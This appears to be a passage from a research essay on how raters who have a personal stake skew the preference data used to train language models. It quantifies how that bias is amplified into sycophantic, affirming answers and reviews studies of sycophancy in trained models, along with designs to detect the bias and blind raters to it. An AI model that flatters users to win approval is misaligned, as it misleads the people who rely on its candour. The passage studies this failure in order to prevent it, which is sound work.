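With impartial raters, the log-odds for the affirming answer are ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.405, so its reward is 0.405 lower than the other answer's. Training multiplies the odds of an affirming answer by e^(5 × −0.405) ≈ 0.13. The odds started even, so affirming answers fall from 50% to 0.13/1.13, or about 12%.

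If all the raters have a stake, the log-odds become −0.405 + 0.6 = 0.195, and they choose the affirming answer 54.85% of the time. Training multiplies the odds by e^(5 × 0.195) ≈ 2.65, and affirming answers rise to 2.65/3.65, or about 73%. The stake raises the share of ratings that favour the affirming answer by only 15 percentage points, but it raises the share of affirming answers from the trained model by 61. It multiplies the model's odds of affirmation over candour by e^(5 × 0.6) ≈ 20.

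If half of the raters have a stake, the reward model learns from the average of their choices, (40% + 54.85%)/2 ≈ 47.4%. The log-odds are −0.103, so training multiplies the odds of an affirming answer by about 0.60, and affirming answers settle near 37%. That is about three times as common as with impartial raters. The candid answer still wins most comparisons, so a developer who looked only at which answer won would think nothing had gone wrong.

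The learned preference reverses when the average reaches 50%. If f is the fraction of raters with a stake, this happens when 40 + 14.85f = 50, or f ≈ 0.67. The table shows how the share of affirming answers depends on the pressure.

| Optimisation pressure | No raters have a stake | Half have a stake | All have a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 47% | 55% |
| 5 | 12% | 37% | 73% |
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 87% |

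At a pressure of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Higher pressure exaggerates whichever side is ahead, so it helps when the raters are impartial and hurts when most of them have a stake. Careless labeling has a more limited effect. If a developer swapped 30% of the impartial raters' labels at random, 31% of answers would be affirming at a pressure of 5. Swapping half of the labels would make them pure noise and raise that share only to 50%.

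The shift would be more abrupt with best-of-N. If the developer kept the best of five answers, 3% of the kept answers would be affirming when half of the raters had a stake, and 97% when all of them did. The whole change would happen when the share of raters with a stake reached 67%, because best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer however small its lead.

The example makes simplifying assumptions. Rewards don't vary among affirming answers or among candid ones. The developer has unlimited labels, the reward model fits them perfectly, and training reaches the ideal result. Every rater with a stake has the same bias, and no other reward signal, such as a safety score, affects the outcome. The pressure of 5 is only an illustration.

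The assumed stake is also near the top of the range that the experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest. At the bottom of that range, a stake would add only about 0.22 to the log-odds. Affirming answers would then reach 29% even if every rater had a stake, and the preference for candid answers would never reverse. In a clearer case, where impartial raters preferred the candid answer 90 to 10, even the full stake of 0.6 would leave affirming answers at about 0.03%. The result also depends on the base model. If only 1% of its answers affirmed the user, the ratings that produced 73% affirming answers in the example would produce 2.6%.

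The danger is therefore greatest for close questions on which most raters have a stake. The share of paid annotators with a stake will rarely reach 67%, unless the question concerns their own trade. The share could easily be that high among users who rate advice about their own conduct. There is good evidence that these users prefer affirmation, even if their stake explains only part of that preference.

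### Evidence from reward models and trained models

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, then scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

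This tilt predicted how sycophancy changed when the researchers applied best-of-N to a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N where the reward favoured agreement and fell elsewhere. Some of the measured tilt may reflect style, since instructions to support the user could have produced more encouraging or confident prose. The researchers also started with finished reward models, so they tested how a tilted reward changes answers but not whether biased raters had caused the tilt.

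Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, provide more direct evidence that differences between groups of raters can pass from their ratings to models. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 5.0 percentage points in emotional awareness, and those trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points in toxicity. The groups had no known difference in what they stood to gain or lose, so the study does not measure the effect of self-interest.

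Biased preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy, because most of it often appears before developers train on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three families of open models on three kinds of sycophancy. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example conversations. However, some of those examples came from other models that had learned from preferences, so raters may have had an earlier influence that the study could not detect.

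Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found something similar for moral questions. They tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development on short accounts, including one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote a verdict into the model's side of the conversation and had the user dispute it. Most models already gave way before the later stages of training, which sometimes raised the average tendency to give way and sometimes lowered it.

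However, preference training strongly influenced which accounts a model gave way on. Two models can have the same average and still give way on different moral questions. A developer who wants to know whether biased ratings have changed a model should therefore compare its answers to each question before and after preference training.

Results also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models already favoured an answer suggested in the question. These models seldom dropped their own answer when a user merely objected, but every model with further training did so more often. Huang and Cai found that many models gave way to objections earlier in training, so the pattern may not be general.

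These findings are consistent with the theorems, which predict that training on preferences can amplify or suppress a behaviour, depending on the labels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often the open model OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct factual answer when a user objected, and the rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on preferences. They then trained the model on pairs in which a large model's answer was always labelled better than a small model's. The rate was 35% with these labels and 0.6% when they reversed them.

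People did not supply those labels, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. The large model was much more sycophantic than the small one, and the trained model learned this difference from answers that looked neutral. Blank and colleagues filtered out as many as 60,000 suspicious examples without removing the effect. A developer who finds that raters do not favour affirming answers has therefore ruled out one cause of sycophancy, but still needs to test the finished model.

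## Testing a set of ratings for motivated judgment

A developer who suspects that personal stakes have biased a set of moral ratings will usually begin by comparing groups of annotators. Landlords, for example, may be more likely than others to prefer an answer that lets a landlord keep a tenant's deposit. Such a gap is easy to find but hard to interpret, because landlords also differ from other people in what they know and believe. A good test therefore varies what annotators stand to gain and keeps everything else the same.

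### Why a gap between groups does not identify a motive

Tappin and colleagues describe this problem in research on political reasoning, where it affects even randomised experiments. In one common design, researchers attribute the same information to a party that the participant either supports or opposes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the party's name affects more than what participants want to believe. Someone who trusts a party's judgment has a good reason to treat its endorsement as evidence. The design therefore violates excludability, the assumption that random assignment affects the answers only through the factor under study.

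Honest people with different beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a landlord says that a tenant stained the carpet, and landlords are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. Before hearing this, an annotator who lets out flats puts the odds that the tenant did it at 1 to 1, and a stranger puts them at 1 to 4. The landlord's claim doubles both odds, to 2 to 1 (a 67% chance) for the annotator and 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) for the stranger. Both have reasoned correctly, but the annotator's starting odds may come from experience or from wishful thinking.

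Developers can ask annotators what they believe before showing them a case, but this only partly solves the problem. According to *Reasoning about climate change*, a link between political identity and judgment is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning if it disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs. Motivated reasoning is still possible, because identity may have shaped those beliefs. The gap between landlords and other annotators could therefore understate motivated judgment if it is adjusted for prior beliefs, and overstate it if it is not. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that scholars now mostly agree that a test can succeed only if experimenters manipulate the motive.

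This suggests that a developer who can create a stake should assign it at random. If the stake comes from annotators' own lives, the developer can swap the parties in a case or have strangers rate the same answers. Either way, it should decide in advance how many annotators it needs, and repeat some items to learn how often ratings change for no particular reason.

### Assigning the stake by chance

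Suppose annotators read about two workers, one fast and one careful, who will share a $10 bonus. A random draw assigns each annotator to one of the workers, and the annotator will receive the same amount as that worker. The annotators then compare two chatbot answers, one that gives most of the money to the fast worker and one that gives most of it to the careful worker. Because the assignment is random, opinions about speed and care should be about equally common in both groups. If annotators tend to prefer the answer that pays them more, and the difference between the groups is too large to be luck, the financial stake caused it.

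Some annotators might produce this result by knowingly voting for their own pay, without believing their verdicts. To help distinguish them from annotators who believe what they say, the developer can announce the draw to half of the annotators before they read about the workers and to the other half afterwards. A rational person should reach the same conclusion from the same facts in either order. If the stake changes how people read the case, it should have a larger effect on those who knew about it from the start. Someone who simply votes for the money can do so in either group.

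Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, applied this kind of test to American ballot propositions. In their first experiment, participants saw endorsements from one party or the other, either before or after reasons for and against the proposition. An endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a reason in favour, but it made no difference whether they saw the endorsements or the reasons first. The endorsements therefore had a large effect, but there was no sign that they led participants to read the reasons in a motivated way.

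The second experiment randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the information, people who argued for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. Among those who knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. An unplanned analysis suggested that about half of this increase came from participants' beliefs shifting towards their assigned side as they read. A user who has spent ten messages defending their conduct to a chatbot is in a similar position to the participants in this experiment. Most annotators, who only evaluate answers, are closer to those in the first.

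The timing test can miss some motivated reasoning, because a person who learns about a stake late may reconsider the case and find new merits in the convenient side. Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to motive. For example, people tend to remember the first and last things they read. A $10 bonus can show whether annotators respond to that stake, but not how much their judgments would change if they owned three flats.

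### Swapping the parties and asking strangers

A developer cannot randomly assign people to be landlords or freelancers, but it can reverse the roles in a case. In one version, annotators judge whether a freelancer wrongs a client by secretly having a chatbot do the work. In the other, they judge whether a client wrongs a freelancer by secretly having a chatbot write the detailed feedback the client had promised. Suppose freelance annotators rate how acceptable the conduct is on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.0 when the freelancer did it and 3.8 when the client did.

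This gap of 1.2 points may only mean that the two acts are not equally bad. The developer therefore also asks people who are neither freelancers nor clients. If they give ratings of 4.6 and 4.1, then

(5.0 − 3.8) − (4.6 − 4.1) = 0.7

and 0.7 points remain that are specific to freelancers. Part of this may still come from knowledge of the trade, for example that clients seldom mind who drafts a product description. Each annotator should see only one version, so that the first answer cannot influence the second.

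When users rate advice about their own conduct, the developer can compare their preferences with those of strangers who rate the same answers. The gap between the two groups reflects both the users' personal stake and what only they know about the situation. A third group, strangers who have read the user's replies to questions about the background, can help separate these causes. Suppose 80% of users, 62% of briefed strangers and 50% of unbriefed strangers prefer the forgiving answer. The briefing accounts for 12 points of the 30-point gap, which leaves 18 for the stake and anything the user did not mention. This could underestimate the effect of the stake, because a self-serving account may persuade strangers too.

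Where possible, the developer should also ask the other party to the quarrel, who knows many of the same events and has the opposite interest in the answer. If each party prefers the answer that favours their own side, ratings from strangers who have read both accounts are a better standard than ratings from strangers who have read only one.

A developer could also check annotators' answers to factual questions about the case, such as when the tenant gave notice or what the repair cost, because these have right answers. Little and Nunnari mention an experiment by Exley and Kessler in which people made basic addition errors when the errors led to more pleasant beliefs. If annotators who let out flats make more mistakes in the landlord's favour than strangers do, but no more in the tenant's favour, a difference in moral outlook would not explain the extra mistakes.

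### How many annotators a test needs

The self-interest experiments suggest that a developer should look for an effect of between 0.14 and 0.39 standard deviations. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If each of two groups has n annotators, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2/n) standard deviations. The true effect, d, then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

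n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The table applies this rule and extends it to two other designs. The third column assumes that 73% of disinterested annotators would choose the blunt answer and that the stake shifts everyone towards the forgiving one. In the last column, d is the difference that remains after subtracting the outsiders' gap.

| Effect (d) | Per group, rating scale | Per group, choice between two answers | Per group, swapped parties with outsiders (four groups) |
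|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 103 | 170 | 206 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 430 | 500 |
| 0.14 | 800 | 1,400 | 1,600 |

A choice between two answers requires more people because it does not record how strongly they prefer one. The swap also requires more people because it subtracts one uncertain gap from another. Detecting a remaining effect of 0.14 would take about 6,400 people in total.

A small test can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 100 annotators per group, a true effect of 0.14 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only about one time in six, so a null result would be weak evidence against an effect. To reach that threshold, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.28, twice the true size.

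The numbers are of people rather than ratings because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each annotator rates m cases and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the m ratings carry about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 cases and a correlation of 0.1, that is about seven, so a developer that pays 100 people for 2,000 ratings would have the equivalent of about 690 independent ratings.

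### Asking the same question again

Asking people the same question repeatedly shows how much their answers change when nobody's stake has changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients reappeared in every session, in a different layout. In the second of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time for three uncontroversial pairs, but only 86–88% of the time for three controversial ones. The inconsistent answers were probably not misclicks, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

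At that level of stability, a person asked the same controversial question twice would give different answers about 20% of the time. This estimate allows for some people changing their minds much more than others. A developer who asks annotators a close moral question twice should therefore expect about one in five to switch answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar instability in a larger study. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, an average of 6–20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the case. Answers were less stable when each patient had several points in their favour. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others varied more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should perhaps follow changes that come from reflection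 but ignore those that come from tiredness, and that people's choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

The participants had nothing obvious to gain from either patient, so these figures are a useful baseline for ratings without a stake. A developer cannot detect a steady bias just by repeating the ratings, but repeating them is more informative when the annotators' stake changes. Suppose 200 annotators rate a case while they expect to benefit from one verdict, and again a month after that benefit has ended. About 40 should switch even if the benefit had no effect, in roughly equal numbers in each direction. If 28 switch away from the verdict that used to benefit them and 12 switch towards it, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. The developer also needs a comparison group whose stake did not change, in case opinion moved for some other reason.

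Inconsistent annotators can also change a majority verdict, even if they have no stake in the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered them out, nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm flipped, because the less consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, and nobody recorded what they had at stake.

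It is also uncertain whether the removed annotators were worse judges. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. By this measure, someone who rates every question about weapons as extremely harmful would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a history question from a request for bomb-making instructions. Filtering on it could remove careful annotators and so make the labels stricter. Different ratings of identical text are clearer evidence of noise, as when one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

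### Annotators' reasons and working conditions

Annotators' explanations may not reflect what caused their choices, so asking for them may not reveal a motive, even if it seems easier. Wu had 50 paid raters compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. For four of the pairs, Wu showed raters the answer they had rejected on the next page, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Raters did not point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases. AI models classified the justifications. In 21% of cases, the rater defended the answer they had rejected. In another 34.5%, the reasons still fitted the original choice, so some raters may have remembered what they liked without noticing the switch, or noticed it and said nothing.

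The page showed only one answer, which made the switch harder to catch, and presumably few raters cared much about the result. People seem to be more alert when the subject matters to them. In earlier studies of moral attitudes cited by Wu, participants noticed between a third and a half of the switches. Wu did not vary what raters had at stake. A follow-up could compare switches that benefit the rater with switches that harm the rater, since a motivated rater should notice the harmful ones more often.

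Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing finished models for traces of annotators' working conditions. They suspect that people who work with distressing material for long periods begin to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and without conditions. Their audit would give a model 200 prompts, split equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would measure, for example, how early each answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation comes before any advice. They plan a pilot on three training stages of one open model but report no results yet. They acknowledge that the pilot could not show that annotators' state caused any difference it found. A direct test would need companies' private records of what each annotator saw and when.

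A developer could still apply the same logic to stakes by checking whether a bias appears only on the relevant topic and only after the stakes change. Suppose a company announces that it will ban freelancers who use chatbots. If freelance annotators then become more forgiving of secret chatbot use, but not of other kinds of dishonesty, and annotators in other jobs do not change, the new stake is a plausible cause. But the announcement might also have started an honest debate among freelancers about what they owe their clients, which could explain the same pattern.

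### When groups of annotators disagree

Differences between demographic groups are especially hard to interpret, because they can reflect experience, values and stakes all at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite older research by Sap and colleagues showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label toxic. Ali and colleagues had American and German raters judge chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

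People also disagreed widely within each group. Agreement on toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An annotator's sex or politics is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer.

The gap between men's and women's ratings has several possible explanations. Women may recognise demeaning remarks that men overlook, because women have heard them before. They may agree with men about the facts but consider the harm more serious. Or people may be judging in their own favour. Men may excuse remarks they might make themselves, and women may be harsher on remarks about women, so neither group's ratings can serve as a neutral standard for the other's.

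A group's view is a legitimate perspective if it rests on facts or principles that its members would accept no matter who benefited, and special pleading if they make an exception for themselves that they would refuse to others in the same position. If the group's ratings differ from outsiders' because of facts the group knows, the developer can give outsiders those facts and see whether their ratings change. For example, landlords who know what it costs to replace a carpet should be able to persuade some people who have never been landlords.

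When a disagreement between annotators rests on a principle, the developer can reverse the roles. Suppose women rate a joke about women's intelligence 0.5 points more toxic than men do. If they also rate the same joke about men 0.5 points more toxic, they probably have a stricter standard for everybody. If men are now the stricter group, favouritism is one explanation, but women might reasonably reply that jokes about women do more damage because some employers believe them. The developer can then test that principle on a group neither side belongs to, such as immigrants who face similar stereotypes at work. Annotators who apply the principle there too are being consistent, but if they apply it only to themselves, they are probably making a special exception.

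Special pleading matters most when the developer treats ratings as evidence of harm rather than, in Coyne's terms, as an exercise of the annotators' authority. Even then, a developer who discards a group's ratings before testing them for special pleading could exclude the people who know most about the harm.

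## Warnings, blinding and impartial framing for judges

If annotators' stakes are biasing their ratings, the easiest change for a developer to make is to what annotators read before they decide. The developer can warn them about the bias, hide what they stand to gain until they have made a first judgment, or ask them to imagine that they could be either party. The evidence is strongest for hiding the stake. A warning removed the bias in one study but not in another, and asking people to justify their ratings did not help. Asking people to imagine themselves in either position can remove a self-serving preference, but it may also change which moral theory they apply.

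### A short lesson on the bias

In the first of five preregistered studies, Lu and colleagues had Americans type tongue twisters and told them that their error rate was 23.4% and another player's was 12.1%. A "decider" then split a £1 penalty between the two players. The unjust decider took 25p from the participant and 75p from the more accurate player, and the just decider did the opposite. Neither the decider nor the other player existed, though bots in a chat room made them seem real.

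Before learning about the penalty, half of the participants read a short text about self-interest bias, which included advice to judge people by whether they had broken a norm such as fairness, regardless of who benefited. They also answered two true-or-false questions about the text. Everyone then rated the decider's moral character on a seven-point scale.

| | Unjust decider, who favoured the judge | Just decider, who did not | Lead of the unjust decider |
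|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 4.35 | 3.88 | +0.47 |
| Lesson | 4.06 | 4.32 | −0.26 |

The abstract reports 668 participants, but the main text reports 688. The larger figure is correct, because the researchers recruited 784 people and excluded 96, and their statistical tests also imply 688.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the lesson eliminated the bias, since the remaining difference of 0.26 points could be due to chance. But an impartial judge should rate the just decider higher. A penalty in proportion to the mistakes would have cost the participant about 66p, so the just decider took 9p too much and the unjust one took 41p too little. Nobody knows how much higher the rating should be, because the study included no ratings from uninvolved people. The lesson moved the ratings 0.73 points in the right direction, but participants may still have been somewhat lenient towards the unjust decider.

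Lu and colleagues tested the lesson again in their fifth study. The 641 participants read stories about wrongdoers, such as a student who cheated in an exam, and imagined either gaining from the wrong or not. Those who imagined gaining rated the wrongdoer 3.04 on average, while the other participants gave an average rating of 2.67, and the lesson did not reliably change this gap.

Lu and colleagues think the results differ because the first study compared a just act with an unjust one, while every act in the fifth study was wrong. Perhaps the lesson mainly helped people notice that the decision they disliked was fair. If so, it might help an annotator who has overlooked a relevant rule, but not one who knows somebody broke the rule and is too forgiving about it.

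Another possible explanation is that the lesson worked and the study missed the effect by chance. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would miss the effect about three times in ten even if the lesson completely removed a bias of 0.39 standard deviations. However, Babcock's team also found that telling people about self-serving bias had no effect on their predictions in a lawsuit. A lesson is easy to include in annotators' instructions, but a developer should not assume that it has worked.

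### Asking for reasons

Many feedback projects ask annotators to explain their choices. In Tetlock's simulated murder trial, expecting to explain their judgments made people more careful with the evidence, but they had no stake in the verdict. Lu and colleagues tested people who did have a stake in their judgments, in three studies with a total of 2,239 participants.

In the first of these studies, with 967 people, half knew they would have to explain their ratings in writing. In the next, with 644 people, half expected a recorded interview about their reasons. Neither requirement reliably reduced the bias. In the last, with 628 people, the researchers told everyone to expect an interview and told half to justify their ratings by social and ethical standards such as norms of justice. Participants who gained from the wrongdoing still judged it more leniently, and the added instruction made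 no reliable difference.

The total makes these results look a little stronger than they are. Only the first two studies, with 1,611 people, could test whether expecting to give reasons helps, because everyone in the last study expected to give them. In the interview study, participants who had heard nothing about an interview still rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for those who had been warned. Participants were also anonymous and online, and nothing happened to those who gave poor reasons. Lu and colleagues suggest testing accountability with an outside audience or real consequences.

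The fifth study combined the lesson with an interview. Some participants expected to explain how they had reached their ratings, and others expected to defend the accuracy of their ratings, which the researchers would compare with other people's. The combination showed no benefit either.

A person who has to justify a rating can just look for reasons that support it, which is how Kunda describes motivated reasoning. Listing reasons against one's own side has worked better. In the lawsuit experiment, students who listed the weaknesses in their own case made predictions that were much less self-serving. So instead of asking raters "Why did you choose this answer?", a developer could ask them for the best reason to choose the other one. This might help, although the lawsuit experiment tested predictions of a judge's award, not moral ratings.

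### Biases that people approve of

A warning about a bias works only if people want to correct the bias, and they do not always want to. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people often notice when a moral concern has influenced their beliefs and think it should have.

In one of their experiments, 1,070 Americans read about one of two similar studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. One study found that ethnic minorities left smaller tips than White customers, and the other found no difference. Participants who learned that the first study found a racial difference rated its quality lower than participants who read only about its methods and aims (3.49 versus 3.84 out of 7). Learning the result of the other study had no such effect.

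The participants who marked the study down were at least partly aware of why. They said they were influenced more by their views on whether it is disrespectful to judge people's tipping by their race (4.24 versus 3.59 out of 7). Yet 74% of all participants said these views had influenced them the right amount, and those who reported more influence were no more likely to regret it.

In an experiment on a political dispute, 800 people read about a study of puberty blockers for teenagers with gender dysphoria. Some worried more about teenagers who might regret treatment, and others about teenagers who might need it and not get it. Both groups were more sceptical of findings that made the mistake they feared more likely, even after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs. More than three-quarters of participants said they had given each concern the right weight.

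Cusimano and Lombrozo studied morally motivated beliefs about facts, not moral verdicts. People treated wishful thinking differently, and attributed less of it to themselves than to others. An annotator who lets out flats might therefore be willing to correct a bias towards landlords once he recognises it as self-interest. But he might also believe that chatbots treat landlords unfairly and that his ratings should make up for it. He could then read the warning, agree that his sympathies had influenced him, and leave his ratings unchanged.

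Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest persuading people that impartiality matters, a remedy they say nobody had yet tried. They also point out that motivated moral reasoning is not always a mistake, since it may be reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a claim that could do harm. A developer therefore needs to say which moral concerns annotators may consider. For example, it could tell them to favor gentler answers for distressed users, or not to try to make up for unfairness elsewhere.

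### Hiding the stake

A developer can blind annotators by hiding the information that gives them a stake, or by revealing it only after they have made a first judgment. Annotators then do not have to recognise or correct their own bias. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool is different because it removes the stake itself.

In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on which one they recommended. They gave more biased advice if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterwards.

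In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) used a similar game in experiments with more than 9,000 advisers. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance was equally likely to be 80% or 40%. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

The draw determined which product was the better choice for the client. If the draw paid nothing, product B was three times as likely to be the bad version as the good one, and its chance of paying fell to 50%. If the draw paid $2, product B's chance of paying rose to about 67%. An adviser whose commission was for the worse product could earn the 15 cents only by recommending against the client's interest.

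In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 299 advisers to see either the commission or the draw first. When the two conflicted, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. When there was no conflict, the order made no reliable difference. All the advisers knew about the commission by the time they recommended a product, so the 17-percentage-point difference is the effect of order alone.

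Showing the commission later was far from a complete fix. Advisers whose commission was for the better product recommended it 86–89% of the time, so confusion about the game probably explains only a small part of the remaining 62%. A developer who can hide a stake until the rating is final should do so. Raters also need to make their first judgment before they see the stake, because advisers who saw the commission and the draw together behaved much like those who saw the commission first.

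Seeing the commission first seems to have affected advisers' beliefs as well as their recommendations. In the main experiment, advisers changed their beliefs less than they should have, especially when the draw conflicted with their commission. Those who chose to see the commission first, and did, responded least to the draw. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia report only weak evidence that these advisers deliberately ignored unwelcome draws, but it fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

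### Who chooses to be blinded

A developer might consider making blinding voluntary. In their main experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. Among people who said they worked in finance or law, 55% chose to see the draw first, as did 45% of a general online sample. When seeing the draw first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 30% still chose it. When seeing the commission first cost the same amount, 41% paid for it.

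Advisers who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to want to learn their commission first. They seem to have been less interested in protection against bias, even though they needed it more. In another task, advisers could choose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice. About 55% of those who had previously chosen to see the draw first chose to wait, compared with about 32% of the others.

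The researchers gave some advisers the order they had not chosen, which shows whether blinding helps people who don't want it. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, seeing it first made them about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them when their interests conflicted with the client's. Among those who wanted to see the draw first, seeing the commission first raised the rate by about 9 points. Blinding therefore helped both groups by a similar amount, so a developer should not leave the choice to annotators.

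The person who sets the order may also have a stake in the outcome. When other participants chose the order for advisers, those paid for good advice were more likely to show the draw first than those paid when advisers followed their commissions. A company that wants a particular verdict could likewise choose what its reviewers see first, so an outside evaluator should set the order for important safety reviews.

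### What a developer can hide

Some stakes in feedback work are easy to hide. If annotators compare a company's new model with an older one or a competitor's, the company can remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. Before they see the new model's results, overseers can decide how much harmful behaviour would block its launch. They can also review its answers mixed with those of earlier models, without knowing which model wrote each one. They will still know that the company wants to launch a model, but not which verdicts on individual answers would favour the launch.

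A stake that comes from a judge's own life is harder to hide. In the dispute over the tenant's deposit, the developer could change the flat to a rented van. An annotator who lets out flats would then have to judge the principle before learning that the case involved a landlord like him. This change would lose some facts that matter for a flat, such as normal wear over a two-year tenancy, because they have no close equivalent for a van. The developer could therefore reveal the original case afterwards and ask for a second rating, which would let annotators consider those facts while preserving their first judgment.

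Users who rate advice about their own conduct cannot be blinded to their role in the situation. A developer could ask them what would be fair in a similar case before they describe their own, but nobody has tested whether this changes their ratings of a chatbot's answers.

### Imagining that you could be anyone

When developers cannot hide a stake from judges, they can ask the judges to reason as though they had none. One way to do this is Rawls's veil of ignorance, mentioned earlier with the dictator games. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) first asked participants what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then gave them an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

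This exercise made participants' later choices more utilitarian, meaning that the choices did more good in total. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical case, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities. Huang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, including that people were merely sticking to their first answer and that any perspective-taking exercise would have had the same effect.

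These participants mostly had nothing to gain, so the results do not show that the exercise removes self-interest. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) come closer to showing this in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, where they asked who should get a scarce ventilator. Giving priority to younger patients should save more years of life, but some people consider this ageist and prefer a rule such as "first come, first served".

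In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 people, Huang and colleagues found that older participants normally opposed giving priority to the young but supported it when they had to imagine not knowing whether they were young or old. The researchers concluded that the exercise had eliminated older people's self-serving bias.

The conclusion depends on what counts as impartial. "First come, first served" also ignores who benefits, and an older person could sincerely prefer it. The exercise may have removed that person's self-interest or replaced one impartial principle with another.

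The arithmetic of the exercise supports the second possibility in some cases. In the footbridge dilemma, a bystander can push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the bystander pushes and one in six otherwise, so a person who cares only about surviving would want the push. Someone who believes it is wrong to use a person this way, however many it saves, has to answer a question that is not about whether the push is wrong.

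Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. A critic can reply that the exercise builds in the consequentialist answer by turning a moral question into a bet on one's own survival. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off instead of maximising total welfare.

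In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants and found something closer to Rawls's prediction. In one version, players gathered wood in fields with many or few trees, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could help mainly where the trees were dense, which raised the group's total, or help the players with the poorest fields. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. They also more often explained their choice in terms of fairness, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position.

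So the exercise does not always favour the same theory, and the result seems to depend on what is at stake and which principles people can choose from. In an even two-person dispute, such as the one over the deposit, there is no larger group to save, so the exercise should be less likely to favour utilitarian answers. It is riskier for questions about whether benefiting many people justifies harming a few, because a developer who uses it there has partly decided the answer in advance.

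### A sample rating instruction

The instruction below is for annotators who compare two answers to a dispute between two people. It does not ask for a justification, because doing so did not reduce the bias in experiments. Nobody has tested the steps together, and the evidence for each comes from a different kind of judgment.

| What annotators read | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
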